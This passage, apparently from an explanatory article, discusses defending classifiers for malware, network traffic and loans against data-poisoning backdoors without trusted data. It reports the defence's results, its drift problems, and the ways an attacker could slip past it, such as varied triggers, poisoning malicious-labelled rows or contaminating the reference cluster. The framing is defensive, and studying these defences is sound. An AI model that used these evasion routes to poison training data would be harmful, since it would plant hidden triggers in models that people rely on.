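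The defence ranks the features with a decision tree and keeps the most important ones, 4 of about 1,100 for network traffic and 16 of about 2,300 for malware. It clusters the benign-labelled rows on those features and trains a model on the largest cluster together with all the malicious rows. It then adds the 5% of clusters on which the model has the lowest loss, retrains, and repeats until it has accepted 80% of the clusters. Finally, it either deletes the rows in the remaining clusters or overwrites their most important features with values from accepted rows.

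Four assumptions take the place of trusted data:

- All the poison is in benign-labelled rows. The defence would miss poison in rows labelled malicious, which an attacker might add to get a competitor's software blocked.
- The trigger uses features that are important for classification. An attacker could include less important ones, although this would probably weaken the backdoor.
- Poisoned rows resemble one another and form small clusters. An attacker could use different triggers in different rows.
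- The largest cluster is clean. This cluster acts as the reference set, so an attacker who gets poison into it contaminates the reference.

Severi, Boboila and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could exploit the last three.

When the assumptions held, deletion worked well. On a sample of 60,000 EMBER files with 4% poison, it reduced the attack success rate from 98.7% to 6.2%, and the retrained malware classifier had a false positive rate of about 2%. With 2% poison, the attack success rate fell only from 59.4% to 21.0%. Overwriting features instead of deleting rows raised it from 59.4% to 68.2%.

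On network traffic, the defence did much worse when the attacker generated triggers that resembled normal connections. Between 31% and 65% of the poisoned rows ended up in the supposedly clean data, although these triggers were also less effective to begin with. Other methods that need no trusted data did even worse. Spectral signatures removed 1,000 rows from a table with 5% poison, but only about 54 of them were poisoned, compared with the 50 expected from random deletion.

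Without trusted data, the screener also can't measure false alarms. The 80% rule rejects a fifth of the clusters in every dataset, even a clean one. Another rule rejects only clusters whose loss changes unusually when they are added to the training data. On the malware files, it reduced the success rate of the same attacks to between 5.6% and 7.0%, but the cut-off for "unusual" is again an assumption.

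### When clean data changes

Even a clean reference set goes out of date. Suppose a lender uses last year's loans to set a threshold that the absolute attribution of income exceeds in 1% of clean rows. Income has weight 2, a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the mean rises to 0.5 this year, the average attribution rises by 1 and about 2% of clean rows exceed the threshold, so the false alarm rate doubles even though nobody has tampered with the data.

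A new natural feature can cause far more trouble. If an employer starts repaying its workers' loans this year, a model trained on current data may give the employer's referral code a weight of 8. No row in the old reference set has that code, so all the workers' rows look like poison. Old control models don't help, because their training data also lacks the code. Malware screeners face a similar problem because a new compiler or packing tool can change many features of harmless files at once.

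With conditional SHAP, drift can change an explanation even if the model stays the same. When the screener updates the reference data, the relationship between income and branch may change, which can flip the sign of the branch's attribution. The background method gives a row the same attributions every year if the screener keeps the model and the background fixed.

One response is to compare trusted datasets from several periods and raise the threshold to allow for the usual amount of change. This reduces false alarms but misses smaller attacks. Comparing branches within the same month misses fewer of them, because a change that affects all branches equally cancels out. This comparison doesn't help if the new employer's workers all apply at one branch.

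The lender could also keep the reference set current by adding recent rows, but unverified rows may be poisoned. If 0.1% of incoming rows are poisoned and the lender adds 100 a month, there is a 70% chance that at least one poisoned row will enter the reference set within a year. If the threshold is the largest reference value, one poisoned row is enough to hide the trigger. For a new referral code, it would be safer to verify the workers and their repayments before adding their rows.
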